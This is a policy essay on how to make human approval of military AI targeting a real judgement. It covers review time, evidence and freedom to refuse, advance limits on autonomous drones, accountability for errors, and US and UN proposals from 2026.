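A well-trained reviewer can still approve a strike without judging it, for instance when the screen shows only the recommendation or when a superior expects every target to be approved. Most proposed rules on military AI rely on a person's approval, so they need some way to tell whether that person exercised judgement. Counting the person's actions is not enough, because requiring an extra click does not make anyone think more about the strike. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) cites a New Yorker report that a person using Maven needed four clicks to get from identifying a target to destroying it.

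### When an approval is a judgement

An approval counts as human judgement if the person could have recognised a reason to refuse, if there was one, and acted on it. To do that, the person needs information, time, an understanding of the system and real freedom to refuse. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares bills that US senators introduced in May and June 2026. It finds that most rely on human judgement as the main safeguard, but none specifies how much time, information or independence an operator needs.

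The person approving a recommendation needs evidence that doesn't come from the recommendation itself. Wood and Rebera describe software that flags an unarmed person as a threat. An operator watches the video, sees no weapon, and takes no further action. An equally careful operator who received only a name and a threat score would have found no grounds to refuse. The approver also needs to know about options the software left out, such as waiting until a clinic closes.

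No single review time suits every target. Suppose 900 of 1,000 targets are clear and need a minute each, while the other 100 are doubtful and need an hour each. Reviewing them all would take 115 hours, an average of 6.9 minutes per target. A rule that guaranteed seven minutes for every target would satisfy an auditor but leave the doubtful ones almost unchecked. Review times that vary with difficulty are a better sign of human judgement. Reviewers who spend about 20 seconds on every target, clear or doubtful, are probably processing them without exercising judgement.

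An approver who misunderstands the system may not use the time and evidence available. For example, someone who believes the software has already compared old and new photographs has no reason to open them. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, says that users' functional understanding of a system is a key component of meaningful human control.

An operator's freedom to refuse depends partly on what happens if they do nothing. With a human in the loop, the system waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it, so a supervisor who is distracted for a minute has in effect agreed. Wood and Rebera warn that people in either position may be unable to intervene, because they trust the machine too much, can't follow every step or can't react fast enough. Rank and incentives also matter, because an officer who has to explain every refusal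 to a general, but never an approval, will not refuse often.

An outsider can partly test from records whether reviewers are exercising judgement. If 20 of 1,000 target nominations are wrong and a reviewer has an even chance of spotting each one, the chance that the reviewer refuses none of them is about one in a million. A unit that never refuses anything therefore has either a nearly perfect list or reviewers who aren't really reviewing it. Planting known errors is a more reliable test, because a commander could fake a healthy refusal rate by telling staff to turn down a few targets a day.

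Either one person must meet all four conditions, or several people must meet them together and be able to reach each other in time. Before the Minab strike, an analyst had noted the changes at the site, but the people choosing targets reportedly missed the note. But the last person to act doesn't have to be the one who judges. An F-16 pilot who releases a bomb through cloud is carrying out a judgement that a targeting cell made earlier. Treating the final step as a formality becomes a problem when everyone in the chain assumes that someone else made the judgement.

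### Judgement exercised before the attack

Some weapons act too quickly, or too far from their operators, for anyone to decide on each target. A person can still exercise judgement beforehand by limiting what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and with how much expected harm to civilians. The chair of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons asked states whether this would count as human judgement, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Reaching Critical Will's newsletter on the talks. Turkey has taken the view that it would, and a United Nations transcript from September 2026 records its position that references to human judgement do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

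The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants limits set in advance, but in addition to human supervision. Since 2021 it has recommended limits on the target types, area, duration and scale of autonomous attacks. In August 2026 it published a working paper on what a binding treaty should contain (ICRC, 2026).

A hypothetical case shows how much judgement can go into such limits. A commander wants to send a swarm of attack drones at night to find the enemy's launch trucks in 20 square kilometres of farmland. Staff expect 20 launch trucks and 200 civilian trucks there. The drones recognise 90 per cent of launch trucks and mistake 1 per cent of civilian trucks for them, so they would destroy 18 launch trucks and two civilian trucks. With two people in each civilian truck, about four civilians would die.

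Now suppose the commander extends the area to include a market town with another 2,000 civilian trucks and no more launchers. The drones would attack 22 civilian trucks instead of two, and the expected civilian deaths would rise from four to 44. Even with a limit of 20 attacks, drones that came across their 40 apparent targets in random order would still destroy an average of 11 civilian trucks, along with nine launchers. So the most important decision about civilians is where to draw the boundary, and a commander could spend a day on it even though the drones will choose each target in a second.

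The commander's judgement holds only while the facts behind it remain true. A count of trucks on a road at three in the morning is a poor guide to traffic at eight, when people drive to work. A limit on duration therefore limits how old the commander's knowledge may become. Advance control is much easier to defend at sea or in the desert than in a town, where a wedding or a column of refugees can change the situation within minutes.

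Neither approach is always better. Someone who looks at each target can notice a bus that no planner foresaw, but the planner may have had a week, a lawyer and several analysts, while the approver has 86 seconds. A staff can also combine the two approaches. It could approve the warehouse strike in advance for any time between two and four in the morning, provided a surveillance drone detects no lights or ambulances at the clinic. The staff would settle the harder questions beforehand, and the crew would only have to check that the clinic met this condition before striking.

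Limits can also loosen without anyone deciding to loosen them. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) give the example of Maven, which began as a video analysis tool and was later adapted by operators for targeting. They call this "intention creep". Article 36 of the Additional Protocol requires states to review new weapons and methods of warfare before using them, and Assaad and Dorsey argue that a legal review of the first use does not cover the second. The same reasoning applies to a commander's limits. If staff extend the permitted area from the farmland to the town without redoing the estimate, nobody has judged the new attack.

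### Who answers for an error

The UN draft text on autonomous weapons states that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines, as Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) notes with approval. However, this statement does not specify which people are responsible.

The state is the easiest to hold responsible, because it is liable for unlawful attacks by its armed forces whether a person approved each strike or set limits beforehand. Individual criminal liability is much rarer, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge and most targeting errors are honest mistakes. After the attack on the Kunduz hospital in 2015, the US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges because it found that nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

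Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. This doctrine, called command responsibility, fits software poorly, because a program is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime. Assaad and Dorsey use the term more broadly. When they write that command responsibility persists whatever the technology, they mean that commanders remain responsible for verifying targets and weighing civilian harm, and can't hand either duty to a supplier.

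Short of a criminal trial, a force still has to decide whom to investigate, discipline or retrain. The table suggests where to look first.

| Error | A person approved the strike | A person set limits beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| An old database entry lists a school as a barracks | Whoever left the entry uncorrected, and the approver if an easy check would have exposed it | Whoever left the entry uncorrected, and the commander who let the weapon rely on it |
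| The software mistakes a bus for a launcher | The approver, if the image showed a bus | The commander who sent the weapon where buses run, and the testers if they missed an obvious fault |
| Civilians arrive after the decision | The crew, if they could see them and still stop the attack | The commander, if the permitted time was too long for the place |
| Someone ignores the rules for using the system | The person who did so, and superiors who tolerated it | The person who did so, and superiors who tolerated it |

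When someone approves each strike, it is easy to find a person to blame, but it may be the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. A captain with 86 seconds, a single photograph and orders to clear the list by midnight is in that position. Asking who could have provided what the captain lacked would be fairer and more likely to prevent the next error. If the captain lacked time, that is the officer who set the pace, and if the captain lacked training, it is whoever put the system into service without providing it.

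Developers are harder to hold responsible. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' decisions drive the outcome. But American law often shields contractors from liability if they built equipment to government-approved specifications and warned the government of dangers they knew about. A company that disclosed its system's error rate may therefore not be liable, which leaves responsibility with the officials who accepted that rate.

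### What American rules require

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, says that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It sets no minimum time for a decision and no test of whether anyone exercised judgement. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States explained that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level differs between weapons and situations. The directive accepts control exercised before an attack. An autonomous weapon must finish its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or request further instructions.

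The directive covers weapons, so it does not govern a decision support system that only recommends targets. It requires a special review for a drone that picks its own target, but not for a program that picks 1,000 targets for people to approve. The directive can also change without a vote. On 5 June 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid deployment of AI and to produce a new version of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline.

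Two days before Trump's order, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and two other groups asked Congress in a letter to write a stricter standard into law. They wanted an operator to approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". Time and information are two of the four conditions, and the letter's objection to "rubber-stamping" comes close to a third.

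The Senate Armed Services Committee went some way towards this in its draft of the annual defence bill for 2027, which it approved in June by 18 votes to nine. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but says more about what it involves. Under the draft:

- operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it and take manual control;
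- the system must give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
- the Pentagon must log failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- nobody may use AI for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

The draft deals fairly well with information and with the technical side of refusing. Records of a system's logic would also help investigators work out who was at fault. But the draft sets no review time, and a stop button doesn't protect officers from superiors who are angry that they used it. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to show that systems work in realistic conditions, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it isn't an attempt to slow it down.

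Some of the senators' separate bills went further on some points. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or unusual outputs for additional human review, giving doubtful targets more time than clear ones. This would work only if the system measured its own uncertainty accurately, and an outdated database entry can produce a high-confidence recommendation. Elissa Slotkin's bill would require evidence that a system's error rate is no higher than that of trained people. Adam Schiff's would have operators assess whether outputs comply with the law and have systems tested in places with a realistic civilian presence. Just Security points out that none of the bills explains how training should address over-reliance on AI.

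According to Liang, the House committee's version told the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind, but left most of the detail to the department.

In July, Representatives Don Beyer (Democrat, Virginia), Tom Barrett (Republican, Michigan) and Sara Jacobs (Democrat, California) introduced a separate House bill. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* describes its two main requirements. Any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon would need "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". For the first five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that isn't AI. Missile defence systems would be exempt from the bill.

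The verification rule is the most concrete requirement in any of these proposals, and it applies to the stage where software recommends a target. Its weakness is that a non-AI source may not be independent of the recommendation. People had made and failed to correct the outdated entry for the Minab school, so a commander could have checked the software's recommendation against that entry and complied with the rule. If 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong, a check that uses separate evidence and catches 80 per cent of the errors would miss four. If the check relies on the same faulty records for 15 of the 20, it would catch only four of the other five and miss 16 in total. The bill would be stronger if it required a source that did not contribute to the recommendation.

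Because the first requirement uses the word "or", a supervisor who watches many weapons at once and can stop them might satisfy it, even if nobody approves each attack.

None of this was law in early December 2026. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the defence bill, which drew on its own June draft and the version the House passed on 22 July. The House published its text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the same day, without a bill number. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that some disagreements were still open. Liang had warned in the summer that the Senate's AI provisions faced an uncertain path. Axios considered the defence bill the most likely vehicle for any limits on military AI, so the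 July bill's prospects also depend largely on the defence bill. Until Congress passes a final text, the June and July provisions are best read as evidence of what legislators were willing to propose.

### What states have agreed with each other

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this mainly to opposition from the United States and Russia. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. As a compromise, a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and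 states will then decide whether to make it binding.

The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough, as bdnews24 (2026) reported in March. The duties to verify targets and avoid excessive harm do already apply to every attack, but the law does not settle how much human judgement those duties require, and states still argue about this.

The CCW GGE on LAWS's draft text, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is another flexible phrase. An earlier version also asked states to make the weapons' effects "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objects to the deletion of this passage, which came closest to requiring that users understand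 the system. The organisation also wants the text to ban systems that inherently lack human control, because the draft sets out duties to preserve control but doesn't make clear that a weapon that can't meet them is unlawful.

Even a strong treaty on these lines would leave out much of the software under debate. The talks concern autonomous weapons, so Maven falls outside them if a person approves each of its recommendations, however quickly. Separate UN talks on military AI, held in June 2026, do cover decision support systems, but so far they have been an exchange of views.

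In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a broader understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two very different versions from him, one that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

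The first version, read literally, would require a person at every step from sorting images to choosing a bomb. The second would allow a president to approve a campaign and software to then choose all its targets. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. It would also be very hard to verify, because an inspector who sees a person at a console can't tell whether that person is free to refuse. The statements are still of some use, because a Chinese or American officer who opposes handing a launch decision to software can now quote their president.

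In a 2021 paper, Michael Horowitz and the defence analyst Paul Scharre suggested an international autonomous incidents agreement, a narrower proposal that might be easier to check. They modelled it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. That agreement required the two navies to keep their distance, signal their manoeuvres and not practise attacks by aiming weapons at each other's ships. It did not limit the number of ships, and officers from both sides met every year to review what had gone wrong.

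Suppose an uncrewed American boat suddenly turns towards a Chinese destroyer. The captain can't tell whether an admiral ordered the turn, the software misread a wave or someone hacked the boat. Under an agreement of this kind, the boat might have to keep at least two kilometres away and signal that it was steering itself, and an American officer might have to explain the turn over a direct line within minutes. The captain would then have a reason to wait. Other ships can see whether a boat keeps its distance, but not whether a human controls it as promised. A government could still call a deliberate provocation a malfunction, but the excuse would become less believable if the government had to repeat it at every annual meeting.

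### Whether pauses cost more than they save

A rule that made people stop and check before every attack could lead to more deaths. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a suspected launch truck is a civilian truck carrying five people, and a ten-minute check would catch half of such errors. The check would save 0.05 lives on average. If there is a 30 per cent chance that a real launcher fires in those ten minutes, and a launch kills two people, waiting would result in about 0.6 deaths on average, 12 times the number the check prevents. The case against waiting is even stronger for a ship under missile attack, since a one-minute pause may lose the ship.

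The other worry is that if one side takes ten minutes over each target and the other takes one, the slower side may lose its guns before it can use them. The law protecting civilians does not depend on reciprocity, so each side must carry out feasible checks even if its enemy does not. But the enemy's speed affects which checks are feasible, and a government will soon abandon a procedural rule if it expects to lose a war because of it.

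These are good arguments against one pause for all attacks, but they are weaker for planned strikes. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the warehouse has become a shelter for 100 people, a day's delay for a check that catches half of such errors saves one life on average. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that the enemy moves the drones during that day and kills ten people with them, the delay loses 0.1 lives on average. These figures are invented and leave out military advantage, but for most targets that can't move, the delay would still save more lives than it loses. If the warehouse is a target in a surprise opening attack, planners can finish the check before the first day, so the rule takes staff time but doesn't sacrifice surprise.

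A pause also makes sense for nuclear decisions, where a mistake would be worst and where a country with secure submarines can wait. The Senate draft bans AI from making the launch decision but doesn't require a pause, so a president could still have only five minutes to act on an AI system's assessment. The draft also leaves out Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons.

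Directive 3000.09 already makes this kind of distinction by exempting some supervised systems from its special review when they defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. The July bill would make a similar one by exempting missile defence. For moving targets in open country, limits on area and duration can serve much of the purpose that a pause would serve elsewhere.

Exceptions for urgent strikes are hard to limit. In a war of drones and mobile launchers, most strikes may be urgent, and staff who dislike the pause can call almost any strike urgent. A rule could instead require the check whenever the target is a building that has been on a list for more than 24 hours, regardless of how staff label the strike. That rule would cover the warehouse, and it would have covered the school in Minab.

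It would not settle the case of an enemy leader who enters an apartment block for half an hour. The building is a reason to attack only while the leader is inside, and the neighbours are at home. The approver has too little time for a full check, and no limit set in advance can make the surroundings safe. Most of the 50 failed strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 involved decisions of this sort. Faster software could help by finding the right floor or counting the lit windows, but if it can't, the commander may have to let the target go.
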